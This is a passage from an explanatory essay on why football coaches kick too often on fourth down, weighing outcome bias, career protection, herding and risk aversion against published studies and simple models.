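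The football version used 5,661 games from 1985 to 2009 and measured strategy by the share of plays on which a team passed. When six points or fewer decided a game, the winner was only 1.8 percentage points more likely than the loser to win its next game, a difference that could easily be chance. Coaches still stuck with their strategy more after close wins than after close losses. A team that passed 10 percentage points more than average would pass about 2.5 points more than average the following week if it had narrowly won, and 1.5 points more if it had narrowly lost. In close games, coaches were also about as likely to revise the offensive plan when the defense allowed an extra touchdown as when the offense scored one fewer.

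Lefgren and colleagues explain this as outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew at the time. Their model can be written in terms of the odds a coach gives to the current plan being the right one:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L \times \begin{cases}\lambda & \text{after a win}\\ 1/\lambda & \text{after a loss.}\end{cases}$$

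$L$ measures how much more likely the final margin would be under the right plan than under the wrong one. It includes everything the game revealed about the plan and hardly changes between a one-point loss and a one-point win, so an unbiased coach, with a $\lambda$ of 1, judges the plan almost the same after either result. A coach with a $\lambda$ of 1.5 counts the result a second time, and his odds that the plan was right are more than twice as high after the narrow win as after the narrow loss.

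This is better evidence of error than the reaction to failed fourth downs, because the coach had so little to learn. It does not entirely rule out a hidden objective, since a coach might change the line-up to satisfy an owner who judges by results. But people make similar errors when nobody is judging them. Lefgren and colleagues cite an experiment in which students chose between two investments, one of which clearly had the higher expected return. In the second round, 23% of those whose choice had turned out badly switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those whose choice had turned out well.

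Outcome bias alone would not make coaches too cautious, because a lucky success should make them too bold. It could still favor kicking, because a coach can easily see that a fourth-down attempt failed but not what the team gave up by punting needlessly, and so has less reason to reconsider punting.

### Options that can lose the game at once

A team that scores a touchdown in the last minutes to come within a point of its opponent faces a choice much like the one on fourth down. It can take the short kick for one point, which usually ties the game and sends it to overtime, an extra period of play. Or it can try for two points with one play from near the goal line, which will probably decide the game immediately.

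The Republic's *'Sudden-Death Aversion' leads to suboptimal choices by NFL coaches, investors* reports on Walker, Risen, Gilovich and Thaler's study of this choice. From 2004 to 2013, 47 teams trailing by seven scored a touchdown in the last three minutes, and 42 of them kicked to tie. Those that kicked won 40% of the time, while two-point attempts succeed about half the time. With only 42 games, the 40% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the comparison does not firmly establish that kicking was worse.

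Walker and colleagues then ran controlled experiments, some of them outside sport. Participants tended to avoid a fast strategy that could bring immediate defeat, even when it gave them a better overall chance of winning than a slower one. They did so partly because they focused on the immediate danger and thought too little about how they might lose later. Participants were also more pessimistic about a risky strategy when they could avoid it than when they had to use it.

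The pessimism is especially relevant to fourth downs because a team on fourth and 2 can kick, while a team on third and 2 has to run a play. If coaches share the participants' tendency, they will think a play is less likely to succeed on fourth down than on third, even though Romer found that results on the two downs were almost the same.

The participants had no coaching job to lose, so people can avoid sudden defeat even without a career reason. The experiments do not show how strong the tendency is among professional coaches, or that every such choice is a mistake. Some participants may have accepted worse odds to avoid the pain of an instant loss or the self-reproach after it. That would not explain the pessimism, because being able to avoid a strategy does not make it less likely to succeed. Behavioral Scientist's *Sudden-Death Aversion* points out that a coach might have good reason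 to play safe even without the bias, since a failed gamble could get the coach fired.

### Whether experience would correct the mistake

The main objection to the mistake view is that highly paid experts who face the same choice every week should learn from their mistakes. Coaches also have strong reason to think hard, while inexperienced participants in a laboratory may have little. Yet Romer notes that Carter and Machol had documented the same caution in 1978, so two decades of practice had not removed it.

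One reply is that the results of individual decisions are too noisy to learn from. On fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35 and 40, Romer estimates that a team early in the game has a 51% chance of winning if it punts. Going for it gives the team a 57% chance if it succeeds and 47% if it fails, for an average of a little over 53%, about 2.5 percentage points better than punting.

Suppose a coach went for it every time and tried to detect this gain by counting wins. A single result, scored as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Even if the coach already knew exactly how often punting teams win, the number of attempts needed would be about

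$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{0.025}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}100.$$

The factor of 2.8 gives the coach an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Outside the last two minutes of each half, the average team in Romer's records made only about 15 attempts of any kind per season. At that rate, one team would need more than 200 seasons to make enough attempts. The whole league would need about seven, assuming every attempt offered the same gain and somebody pooled the results.

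Competition would also be slow to remove coaches who handle fourth downs badly, because luck obscures the effect on their records. Romer's estimate of the gain from better fourth-down choices comes to only about 1.7 wins over five seasons. If every game were a coin flip, luck alone would typically move a team's five-season total by 4 or 5 wins in either direction, so an owner comparing records could hardly tell which coaches handled fourth downs well.

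But counting wins is a very inefficient way to learn. A coach who knew the break-even probability would only have to check whether attempts succeed more than 39% of the time. If the true rate is 64%, about 30 attempts would be enough. Third downs could provide these quickly. Romer's counts imply that a team plays about 200 a season, although only some are with a yard to go. Coaches therefore have little excuse, even with the noise, for badly misjudging their chance of success, unless they fail to see that third-down results apply to fourth down.

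Even an experienced coach may not know the break-even probability. To work it out, a coach has to know how likely the team is to win after a success, after a failure and after a punt, and experience is a poor guide to the small differences between those chances. A coach with twenty 16-game seasons has seen 320 regular-season games. Brill and colleagues used more than 4,000 games and could still make a confident recommendation on only about half of fourth downs. So coaches could know the game very well and keep making the same mistake until they accepted someone else's calculations.

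Romer predicted that if coaches were making mistakes, better data and formal analysis should gradually bring their choices closer to the benchmark. Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* that coaches did become more willing to take the risk between 2014 and 2022. Learning is only one possible reason for this change.

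## The view that coaches protect their careers

A coach who knows the break-even probability may still kick, because people can blame him for a failed attempt that everyone saw him choose. If he punts and the opponent then scores, they blame the defense. Kicking can therefore serve the coach's interests even when the attempt would be better for the team. Economists call this conflict between what an employer wants and what benefits the person hired to decide an agency problem, and Romer lists it among the possible reasons for coaches' caution.

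Coaches occasionally come close to saying in public that they protect their careers. In December 2007, Brian Billick's Baltimore Ravens trailed the winless Miami Dolphins by three points and had fourth and goal with seconds left. Billick chose to kick a field goal, which tied the game, and the Ravens lost in overtime. When reporters asked why he hadn't gone for the win, he said he could "imagine what the critique would have been" after a failed attempt, according to Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction*. The Ravens fired him later that month.

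Bill Belichick of the New England Patriots was criticized in 2009 after he went for it on fourth down late in a close game, failed and lost. Tax Foundation's *Bill Belichick Frederic Bastiat* argues that the criticism was out of proportion to the risk he had taken, and some analysts thought he had made the right call.

### What the view has to assume

Fear of losing the job does not by itself give a coach a reason to kick. If owners fire coaches for losing, a choice that raises the chance of winning also makes the job safer. Romer makes a similar point about risk aversion, arguing that even someone who suffers badly from a loss and gains little from a win should maximize the chance of winning. The career view works only if people judge the call separately from the result of the game.

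Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which going for it raises the chance of winning, and $W$ what a win is worth to the coach. Let $b$ be the blame he expects for a failed attempt, over and above any blame for losing the game, and $c$ the extra credit he expects for a successful one. If the chance of success is $p$, a coach who looks after himself goes for it when

$$\Delta W > (1-p)\,b - p\,c.$$

If $b$ and $c$ are both zero, the coach goes for it whenever the team should, however much he fears for his job. If they are equal, he would be too bold on fourth and 1, because attempts there succeed about 64% of the time and he can therefore expect more credit than blame. Blame gives him a reason to kick there only if it is more than about 1.8 times as large as credit.

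People do judge others by luck. In an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn (*Understanding Outcome Bias*, 2019), some participants judged how much effort others had made. Luck swayed their judgments even though they could see the effort exactly, and using independent third parties as judges did not reduce the bias. An owner could therefore know that an attempt was right and still think less of the coach when it failed. But the same bias should make owners think too well of a coach whose attempt succeeds, so it does not explain why blame would outweigh credit.

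Irrational Labs, a consultancy, applies the idea of omission bias to fourth downs. People judge an action that causes harm more severely than inaction that causes the same harm, which might explain why coaches are blamed more for a failed fourth-down attempt than for a punt. A punt is also an action, but it is so routine that it may not look like a decision.

### How the league received Romer's paper

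Michael Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball*, made the best-known case that coaches protect their careers in ESPN's *If I Only Had The Nerve* in December 2006. He reported that the average team went for it on fourth down 15.1 times in 2001, before Romer circulated his paper, and 14.5 times in 2005. Coaches had heard of the paper by then, because a reporter had asked several of them for comment. Bill Cowher of the Pittsburgh Steelers joked that coaches who listened to the professor might end up looking for professors' jobs.

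Lewis thought it most likely that coaches understood Romer's argument and cared about something besides winning, because the other explanations seemed unlikely to him. Academically minded people in NFL front offices had looked for flaws in Romer's paper for more than four years without finding a serious one. He also doubted that the argument was too hard for coaches, who spend countless hours on film, schemes and salary caps, often with highly educated assistants.

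Lewis thought the pressure came from other coaches, whose opinions matter because they provide many of the jobs. A head coach who loses his post often becomes an assistant to an old friend. A coach who goes for it far more often than anyone else is very visibly telling those friends that they have been doing it wrong, which is "a risky career move" even if it wins games. Lewis doubted that the pressure came from fans, who usually shout for the attempt on short fourth downs, from owners, who mostly want to win and leave the details to the coach, or from the media, which coaches tend to regard with contempt.

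The fall in attempts is weak support for this, since it is less than one attempt per team per season. The elimination is also less secure than it looks, because a coach who could understand Romer's argument may never have worked through it, and a coach who is clever about blocking schemes can still have poor intuitions about probability. Even people who know an organization well can disagree about whether its errors are deliberate. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey on investment proposals in which 80% of respondents thought that revenue forecasts were too high. Of those, 37% thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36% attributed it to inexperience.

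### Safety in doing what others do

Lewis compared coaches to fund managers who avoid large investments that would set them apart from their peers. The standard model of such behavior comes from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which shows that managers who care about their reputations can rationally ignore what they know and copy other managers.

The model has two managers, a leader and a follower, who decide in turn whether to invest. It works as follows.

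1. The investment will turn out well or badly. Each manager privately receives a signal about which it will be.
2. A smart manager's signal is informative and a dumb manager's is noise. Nobody knows who is smart, including the managers themselves.
3. The leader acts on its signal, so the follower can work out what that signal was.
4. Future employers see both decisions and the result, and revise their estimates of how likely each manager is to be smart. The managers care only about these estimates.

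Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers tend to receive the same signal. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, puts it as smart managers observing "a piece of the same truth". Suppose that half of managers are smart, that smart managers' signals are right 80% of the time and always agree with each other, and that good and bad investments are equally common. If employers took both decisions at face value, Bayes' rule would give these chances that the follower is smart:

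| Follower's choice | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the leader's | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong alone hurts a manager's reputation much more than being wrong in company, because two smart managers can both be unlucky but never disagree. When the follower's signal contradicts the leader's, the signals cancel out, so either choice has an even chance of being right. Followers who act on their own signal end up with an average reputation of 33%, compared with 56% if they copy the leader. Employers will eventually realize that followers copy, and then they will learn nothing from it, so the follower's reputation will stay at the original 50%. That is still better than 33%, so the follower copies.

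In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding doesn't require smart managers' signals to agree. If the investment was already likely to be good, a follower with a bad signal will still copy a leader who invests. The two signals cancel and the original odds still favor investing, so the follower is more likely to be right, and to look smart, by investing.

A coach who goes for it at midfield and fails is like the manager who was wrong alone. A coach who punts is even better protected than the model predicts, because nobody finds out whether an attempt would have worked. After a loss in 2016, Rex Ryan of the Buffalo Bills defended his decision by insisting that "any coach in America would have done the same thing". InsideHook reports that a newspaper analysis of play-calling that season supported his claim, but the Bills fired him shortly afterwards.

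Romer accepts that herding could magnify a habit the league already has, but objects that herding cannot explain why the habit is cautious. Within the model, the objection is correct, because the follower would have copied the leader just as readily if the leader had done the opposite. In a league that usually went for it, coaches would be afraid to punt.

Herding could still be part of the explanation if something else accounted for why coaches lean toward kicking. Romer considers the possibility that kicking made more sense when offenses were weaker, and that coaches never fully adapted. Because coaches were already too cautious in the 1970s, Romer thinks this would require implausibly slow adjustment. But we would expect slow adjustment if each coach were afraid to change before the others did. Herding combined with an outdated habit is therefore a possible explanation, but it needs evidence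 that kicking was once the right choice in these situations. Otherwise, the lean toward kicking has to come from a tendency to blame coaches more for failed attempts than for failed punts, or from the coaches' own misjudgment or dislike of risk.

### Job security in college football

If coaches kick to protect their jobs, those more likely to be fired should kick more often. Owens and Roach (2018), in *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*, tested this with head coaches in college football, where coaches can move up to better jobs as well as lose their current ones.

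They first used historical data to predict, from information available before a season, whether a coach would be fired or promoted after it. This gave each coach one index for his risk of being fired and another for his prospects of promotion. They then compared these indices, along with other relevant data, with his fourth-down choices during the season. Coaches more likely to be fired attempted fewer fourth downs, and coaches more likely to be promoted attempted more. The less secure coaches were therefore more likely to make choices that reduced their teams' chances of winning.

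Comparing coaches who lost their jobs with those who kept them could get the causation backwards, since bad fourth-down calls during the season might have cost some of them their jobs. Predicting job security using only information from before the season avoids that problem, but two others are harder to remove. A coach in danger often has a weak team, for which kicking may more often be correct. He may also be in danger because he has made poor decisions for years, in which case a lack of skill would explain both his caution and his insecurity. Changes in the same coach's choices as his job becomes more or less secure are therefore better evidence than differences between coaches.

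There is a plausible argument for expecting the opposite of these findings. A coach who will be fired unless the season goes unusually well has little to lose, so he should take chances that a secure coach would avoid. Here he wouldn't even have to accept worse odds, since the attempts in question raise the chance of winning.

A coach who expects to be fired might avoid gambles partly because he will soon need another job. The Sports Economist's *Rational Irrationality in Professional Football* develops Lewis's argument by noting that new head coaches often inherit bad teams. If one of them loses while ignoring conventional wisdom, other coaches may blame his judgment instead of his players, whereas a coach who loses conventionally remains employable. Owens and Roach's result in *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* also fits a finance model in *The delegated portfolio management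 problem* (2009), in which fund managers with good reputations gather their own information and those with poor reputations copy others. But the result is a general tendency, so a few coaches who are certain to be fired may still gamble.

### Interim coaches and secure coaches

Interim coaches, who take over when a team fires its head coach during the season, are often trying to win the permanent job, so they still have something to lose. Pro Football Rumors' *The NFL's Interim Coaches Since 2000* (2025) counts 12 who went on to get the permanent job with the same team. Interim coaches also tend to inherit losing teams, which fall behind and have to go for it whatever the coach prefers. Their rate of attempts, high or low, would therefore be weak evidence about whether freedom from job risk makes coaches bolder.

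Coaches with secure jobs offer a better test of the career view, but the evidence about them is mixed. The Sports Economist cites a ranking of coaches' fourth-down choices from 1997 to late 2006. The five coaches most likely to go for it, including Belichick, Bill Parcells and Cowher, had all won championships or had long records of success, while the five least likely were new to the NFL. The career view predicts this pattern, but the article acknowledges that the successful coaches may owe their success partly to taking such risks. It suggests checking how they behaved before they were established.

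Sean Payton, one of the cautious newcomers in that ranking, fits the prediction. *The reward isn't always greater than the risk for aggressive coaches* (Maaddi, 2024) reports that by 2024 he was drawing criticism for aggressive calls that failed. But the whole league had also become more aggressive over the same period.

Other secure coaches were cautious, at least relative to the league. In 2022, theScore's *Inside the NFL's 4th-down numbers and this season's interesting trend* listed Belichick, Pete Carroll and Mike Tomlin, three of the best-established coaches, among those who preferred to kick. Carroll's Seattle Seahawks ranked 31st of 32 teams in fourth-down aggressiveness from 2017 to 2023, according to NBC Sports' *NFL head coach fourth down decisions*. His successor, Mike Macdonald, ranked sixth in his first year as a head coach. But several other teams with first-year coaches went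 for it far less in 2022 than before, so inexperience does not reliably make coaches bold either.

A better comparison would separate the effect of job security from that of ability. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* does this for stock analysts. It tests whether a sudden gain in reputation changes how much analysts herd by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability. A similar study of football would compare coaches who had just received long contracts with equally successful coaches who had not.

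### Whether failed attempts cost coaches their jobs

NFL coaches who win are rarely fired. Sports Illustrated's *NFL Owners Need to Evaluate Head Coaches Based on Who They Are* (2023) reports that 238 of the 246 teams that had reached the playoffs since 2003 kept their coach. Of the other eight coaches, four retired, one was an interim, and three were fired. Farnell, Berri and colleagues (2021), in *Race and Coaching Hierarchy*, likewise found that poorly performing coaches were more likely to lose their jobs.

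Good fourth-down decisions do not protect a coach who loses too often for other reasons. Vice Sports reports that a *New York Times* model rated Chip Kelly's decisions for the Philadelphia Eagles in 2015 as exceptionally good, but the team finished with seven wins and nine losses and fired him.

In college football, schools fire coaches for losing even though it seldom helps. Adler, Berry and Doherty found that very bad teams improved slightly and briefly after replacing their coach, while mediocre teams got worse (University of Colorado Boulder, *New study examines record of football teams after coaching changes*, 2012). Such schools may well be punishing coaches for bad luck, but that does not mean they punish failed fourth-down attempts in particular.

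To show that, a study would have to compare coaches with similar teams and records, and find that those with more failed attempts were more likely to be fired. None of this evidence comes from such a comparison. Billick and Ryan lost their jobs after making the conventional choice, but two cases cannot show whether that choice usually helps coaches keep their jobs.

A coach can act on a fear of blame even if the fear is unfounded. But if failed attempts don't endanger his job, a coach who kicks to protect it is making a mistake as well as pursuing a hidden objective, because his team wins less often and his job is no safer. Learning what gets coaches fired might then change his choices, even if a chart of break-even probabilities would not.

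### How much of the gap job risk can explain

The career view combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that a coach in more danger kicks more than he otherwise would. The other is that this danger explains why coaches in general kick so much. As a rough approximation, a coach's excess kicking can be written as

$$G = g_0 + \beta r,$$

where $r$ is his risk of losing the job, $\beta$ is the effect of that risk, and $g_0$ is the excess that would remain if the risk were zero. Owens and Roach's results suggest that $\beta$ is positive. For job risk to explain the average gap, $g_0$ would also have to be close to zero.

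Fear of being fired probably doesn't fully explain coaches' caution. Sandholtz and colleagues found that coaches generally chose cautiously between 2014 and 2022, especially in their own half of the field, though some of this caution may have been justified because the benchmark is least certain there. Coaches as secure as Carroll and Tomlin were among those who preferred to kick. In Walker and colleagues' experiments, people with no job at stake also avoided strategies that could lose immediately.

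Changes over time support the same conclusion. Coaches became bolder while their jobs remained precarious. Three Penny Press (2026), a student newspaper, counted ten head-coaching vacancies after the 2025 season, nearly a third of the league, although at least one coach had left by choice. A constant risk of being fired cannot explain a change in behavior, unless coaches are now blamed less for failed attempts, perhaps because they can cite the calculations.

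The evidence therefore supports the claim that job risk shifts some decisions, at least in college football, but not the claim that it explains most of the gap in the NFL.

A broader version of the career view is harder to rule out. Lewis's argument was about standing among other coaches, and a coach whom no owner would fire may still care about that. In this version, every coach loses standing after a failed attempt, so comparing secure coaches with insecure ones would miss most of the effect. But a coach who minds blame this much behaves almost exactly like one who simply dislikes gambling. *Revisiting Romer* (Goff and Locke, 2019), using data from 2002 to 2013, attributes a substantial part of the gap to risk aversion instead of misjudgment, a finding compatible with either motive.

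## The view that coaches dislike risk

A punt or a field goal is usually the steadier choice on fourth down, so perhaps coaches kick because they dislike risk. Ordinary risk aversion can't be the reason, though. People turn down fair bets on money because losing $1,000 hurts more than winning $1,000 helps. A football game almost always ends in either a win or a loss. If $P$ is the chance of winning and a coach values a win at $u_W$ and a loss at $u_L$, the average value of the game to him is

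$$P\,u_W + (1-P)\,u_L = u_L + P\,(u_W - u_L).$$

This rises with $P$ no matter how much he dislikes losing. As Romer argues, a coach who dreads losing should therefore choose the option more likely to win.

Caution about points is more reasonable. If getting any score is what matters, a touchdown might be worth less than seven-thirds of a field goal, and a calculation based on average points would exaggerate the case for going for it. We can't test this with the final scores of real games, because teams adjust their play to the score late in the game. For example, a team trailing by two settles for a field goal, which makes close finishes more common.

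Romer therefore built artificial games out of first halves. He sorted the real games into ten groups by the bookmakers' forecast, then added together the half-time scores of every pair of games within a group, which gave 26,718 results. In these, three extra points early in the game raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points, and seven extra points raised it by 16.2, about 2.4 times as much. A touchdown is therefore worth slightly more than 7/3 of a field goal, because margins of four and seven points were considerably more common than margins of one or two.

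### Teams that are behind

A losing team should welcome risk, at least in points, because steady play will probably leave it behind. Romer looked at 3,065 fourth downs after the first quarter on which the team with the ball trailed by at least four points but still had a realistic chance of winning. According to the first-quarter analysis, which doesn't count risk as an advantage, going for it was the better choice on 1,147 of them. Teams went for it only 596 times.

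These teams were still much bolder than usual, making 52% as many attempts as the analysis favored, compared with 11% in first quarters. But they should have made more attempts than the analysis favored. Caution about points can't explain the shortfall, because in these situations such caution makes a team more likely to lose.

In *The Dynamics of the Performance–Risk Relationship Within a Performance Period*, Lehman, Hahn and colleagues (2011) studied 22,603 fourth-down decisions from 2000 to 2005 and also found that risk-taking varied with the score, in a way that depended on the time left. They explain this by shifts in attention: early in a game, people concentrate on getting or staying ahead, but as the deadline approaches, those who are behind concentrate on avoiding disaster. On this account, a coach's attitude to risk changes with the score and the time left.

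### Swings in the chance of winning

These objections don't rule out one kind of risk aversion. During a game, a coach may dislike a fall in his team's chance of winning more than he likes an equal rise. He might then punt even when going for it would win more games on average.

A coach's caution could reflect someone else's dislike of risk. Romer notes that if fans dislike risk and buy fewer tickets when their team gambles, a cautious team wins less but may not earn less. If owners dislike risk, they are giving up profit for something they value more. If coaches and players dislike risk, they might accept lower pay in return for playing cautiously, or they might play cautiously without consequence, which would be an agency problem. The explanation involving fans is the least convincing because, as Lewis observed, fans tend to shout for the attempt on short fourth downs.

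Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat chances this way. In a 1999 study that Romer cites, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink offered people gambles that paid in lottery tickets instead of money. A ticket is only a chance of winning, so the best choice is the gamble that yields the most tickets on average, however cautious the person is about money. Participants departed from this rule even more than they did when the prizes were money. In gambles without long-shot prizes, which are most like a fourth down, they were considerably risk-averse.

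The dislike would have to be strong to explain what coaches do. Take fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35 and 40 again, where a punt leaves a 51% chance of winning, a successful attempt 57% and a failed one 47%. Suppose a coach counts each percentage point lost, relative to the punt, $\lambda$ times as heavily as each point gained. He is indifferent when

$$0.64 \times 6 = \lambda \times 0.36 \times 4,$$

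where 0.64 is the chance of success. This gives a $\lambda$ of about 2.7, which Romer rounds to three.

The same sum can be done for any fourth down. If $p$ is the chance of success and $p^*$ is the break-even probability, the weight at which kicking becomes as attractive as going for it is

$$\lambda = \frac{p/(1-p)}{p^*/(1-p^*)}.$$

This lets us check whether one weight would account for coaches' choices in different places. The figures below use the success rates and break-even probabilities from Romer's data. The second row differs slightly from 2.7 because of rounding.

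| Situation | Break-even | Success rate | Weight needed to justify a kick | What teams did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and 1, own half | about 50% | 64% | 1.8 | Usually kicked |
| Fourth and 1, opponent's 35 to 40 | 39% | 64% | 2.8 | Kicked about half the time |
| Fourth and goal on the 2 | 18% | 45% | 3.7 | Kicked all nine times |
| Fourth and goal on the 1 | 16% | 62% | 8.6 | Kicked about half the time |

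The first two rows fit well with coaches who typically count losses just under three times as heavily as gains. Such coaches would kick in their own half and be split at the opponent's 35 to 40. But they would nearly always go for it from the 1 and usually from the 2, which real coaches didn't do. For coaches to kick half the time from the 1, half of them would need to count losses more than eight times as heavily as gains.

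Rounded distances explain some of this, since a long fourth and goal on the 1 is almost a fourth and 2. But even if its success rate were only 45%, the weight needed would be 4.3. For a long fourth and 1 at the opponent's 35 to 40, with a success rate of 55%, the weight would be 1.9. A dislike of falls in the chance of winning could therefore explain a good deal of caution in midfield, but there must be another cause near the goal line. Romer suggests one possible cause, a tendency to overvalue points scored quickly. This would make a sure field goal look better than it is, but it can't explain punts.

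A coach who dislikes swings in his team's chance of winning also seems to gain nothing by punting. That chance has to reach either 0 or 100% by the final whistle. For a team that starts at about 50%, the squares of all the changes must add up, on average, to about 0.25 (with chances written as fractions). The fourth-and-1 attempt contributes about 0.0023 of this, or less than 1%. Punting leaves the same uncertainty to be resolved on later plays, and it lowers the team's chance of winning by more than two percentage points.

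A coach may mind only the setbacks that follow directly from his own decision. That would give him a reason to punt, but it is very close to a fear of blame or regret. He may also fail to look beyond the next play. Romer describes both possibilities for people who turn down a series of gambles that is almost certain to pay off overall. They may find the many small setbacks too unpleasant, or they may not realize how favorable the final total would be.

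### Estimating coaches' tolerance for risk

Sandholtz, Wu, Puterman and Chan made the most thorough attempt to measure coaches' attitude to risk. Most studies assume that a coach wants to win and measure how far his choices fall short of the best ones. Sandholtz and colleagues instead used inverse optimization. They assumed that a coach's choices were optimal for some objective, and looked for the objective that brought those choices closest to optimal.

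The objectives they considered were quantiles. If we list the possible results of a choice from worst to best, the 30% quantile is the result 30% of the way up the list. A coach who maximizes a low quantile judges each option by how it turns out when things go fairly badly, and one who maximizes a high quantile by how it turns out when things go well. On fourth and 4 at the 38-yard line, within field-goal range, low quantiles favor a punt, middle ones a field goal, and high ones an attempt at a first down.

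They fitted this model to the 2014 to 2022 seasons as follows.

1. They sorted fourth downs by yards to go and by field position in ten-yard bands, and counted how often each choice led to each possible next situation. Because coaches choose when to go for it, which biases the results of actual attempts, they added third-down plays, treated as if they had been fourth downs, as Romer had done.
2. They valued each result by the points scored on the play plus the expected scoring margin over the rest of the game, assuming that both teams then played like the league average. They call this the next-state value.
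3. For each quantile, they worked out which choice was best in every situation. They smoothed the estimates first, because attempts were so rare in some situations that the raw ones produced isolated patches of the field where going for it looked best for no good reason.
4. They chose the quantile whose recommendations disagreed with the fewest actual decisions.
5. They repeated all this on 200 resampled sets of games to see how much the answer varied.

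The model applies the quantile only to the result of the fourth-down play and averages over the rest of the game. Sandholtz and colleagues thought it implausible that coaches bring the same attitude to risk to every later decision. They had too little data to include the score and the clock when defining situations, so they ran the analysis separately for teams with different chances of winning.

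With one quantile for each half of the field, the best fit did not match 15% of decisions. Part of this accuracy comes from the many fourth downs that are easy to predict because nearly every coach kicks on them.

For comparison, Sandholtz and colleagues applied the same procedure to the recommendations of Ben Baldwin's win-probability model, which they call the 4th Down Bot. Coaches generally acted as if they were maximizing low quantiles. Their estimated quantile was below the bot's in both halves of the field and at almost every level of win probability. The gap was largest in a team's own half when the team was unlikely to win. In the opponent's half, when the chance of winning was below 5%, coaches took about as much risk as the bot recommended.

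Individual coaches were much alike in their own half. Whatever their team's chance of winning, none had a typical estimate above that of a policy that maximizes average points. They differed far more in the opponent's half. When their teams had less than a 20% chance of winning, about half the coaches were bolder there than that policy, and four (Matt Nagy, Jay Gruden, Mike McCarthy and Doug Pederson) were bolder than even the bot.

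Coaches with less than a 20% chance of winning were much bolder in the fourth quarter than earlier in the game. This may be a sensible response to the time left. A team that punts late in a game it is losing may never get the ball back, so kicking is often a worse choice than it would have been earlier. Because the chance of winning is similar in both cases and the model leaves out the clock, such a response would appear in the results as a greater tolerance for risk.

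### What the estimated quantile means

The model can describe coaches' choices without explaining them. Sandholtz and colleagues show this by varying the number of regions. There are only three possible choices, so once the field is split into three suitable regions, the model can assign each region a quantile that recommends whatever coaches usually did there. It then fits as well as a model with a separate quantile for each of the 99 situations. Many different sets of quantiles fit equally well, so the quantiles are underidentified.

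They used two regions to avoid this, dividing the field at midfield. A split at the 40-yard line fitted equally well, but midfield was easier to interpret. Even then, several quantiles often tied for the best fit, so they reported the middle one. Ties are the biggest problem at the extremes, because a coach who always punts would make the same choices even if he became more cautious.

The bot's results raised a more serious problem. Its only objective anywhere on the field is to maximize the chance of winning, so its tolerance for risk should be the same in both halves of the field. But like the coaches, it appeared more tolerant in the opponent's half. This surprised Sandholtz and colleagues, who suggest that it may partly reflect selection in the data, since better teams face more of their fourth downs in the opponent's half, and partly the complicated structure of the bot's model.

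The quantile itself may be part of the reason. Take a simplified fourth down on which a kick has a certain value, success is better than the kick and failure is worse. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its result at any quantile up to $1-p$ is failure, and at any higher quantile it is success. A coach who maximizes quantile $\tau$ therefore goes for it when

$$p > 1-\tau.$$

A coach who maximizes a quantile requires the same chance of success everywhere, no matter how much he stands to gain or lose. A coach who maximizes the average goes for it when $p > p^*$, so he will look like a quantile maximizer with $\tau = 1-p^*$. By Romer's figures, $\tau$ is about 0.50 in a team's own half, 0.61 at the opponent's 35 to 40 and 0.82 on fourth and goal from the 2. He therefore appears to tolerate more risk as he approaches the opponent's goal line, although his objective never changes.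 These numbers are only rough, because real plays have more than two results and real kicks can fail, but the bot's estimates shift in the predicted direction.

The higher estimates for coaches in the opponent's half are therefore weak evidence that their attitude to risk changes at midfield. Comparing coaches with the bot within the same half is safer, and by that comparison they were too cautious in both. But the gap between coaches and the bot may be overstated, because the bot shares the biases that Daly-Grafstein and Lopez found in the data, and its recommendations leave out the uncertainty that Brill and colleagues measured.

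Some of the choices in Romer's data fit a coach who maximizes a quantile better than one who dislikes losses. A coach with a quantile of 0.37 would want a 63% chance of success before going for it. He would be almost undecided on fourth and goal from the 1, where teams succeeded 62% of the time, and on fourth and 1 at the opponent's 35 to 40, where they succeeded 64% of the time. Teams kicked about half the time in both situations. He would kick from the 2, where the success rate was 45%, and teams always kicked there. Only the kicks from a team's own half would require a lower quantile.

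Three cases from around 2000 prove little, but they suggest that coaches ask whether a play will probably work and pay too little attention to what happens if it fails. It would be strange for a coach to want to decide this way, because a failure on the opponent's 2 leaves the team little worse off than a field goal would. Insisting on good odds there makes sense only as a rule of thumb. If the coach's aim is to win, using that rule is a mistake, even though it appears in the model as a preference.

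Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge that a coach's real objective is probably not a quantile, and that it may combine winning with social conformity, experience and other things. Sandholtz told BYU News that coaches also think about their reputation with owners, managers and fans, and that the model accounts for this through each coach's risk parameter. A low estimate of that parameter can therefore come from a dislike of risk, a fear of blame or a belief that the play is unlikely to work, so the paper's conclusion that the method can reveal *why* coaches decide as they do is too strong.

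### Kickoffs

If coaches generally dislike risk, that should affect their other decisions too. *Are NFL Coaches Risk and Loss Averse?* (2011), by Urschel and Zhuang, examined two choices on kickoffs in the 2009 season. The kicking team can kick the ball deep, as it normally does, or try a surprise onside kick, a short kick that it hopes to recover. If the receiving team catches the ball behind its own goal line, it can run with it or accept a touchback, which at the time gave it the ball on its own 20-yard line.

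*What NFL Coaches and Investors Have In Common* (Hough, 2011) reports that Urschel watched all 267 games and took notes on 2,592 kickoffs. The receiving team came out ahead by an average of 1.39 points on the next possession after a regular kickoff, compared with 0.88 after a surprise onside kick. The surprise kick was apparently the better choice for the kicking team, yet onside kicks of all kinds made up only 2% of kickoffs.

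That is only about 50 kicks, and not all of them were surprises. The difference in points had a p-value of 0.68, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two-thirds of the time. The past average for surprise kicks also overstates what a bolder coach could expect, because opponents would prepare for them if coaches tried them more often.

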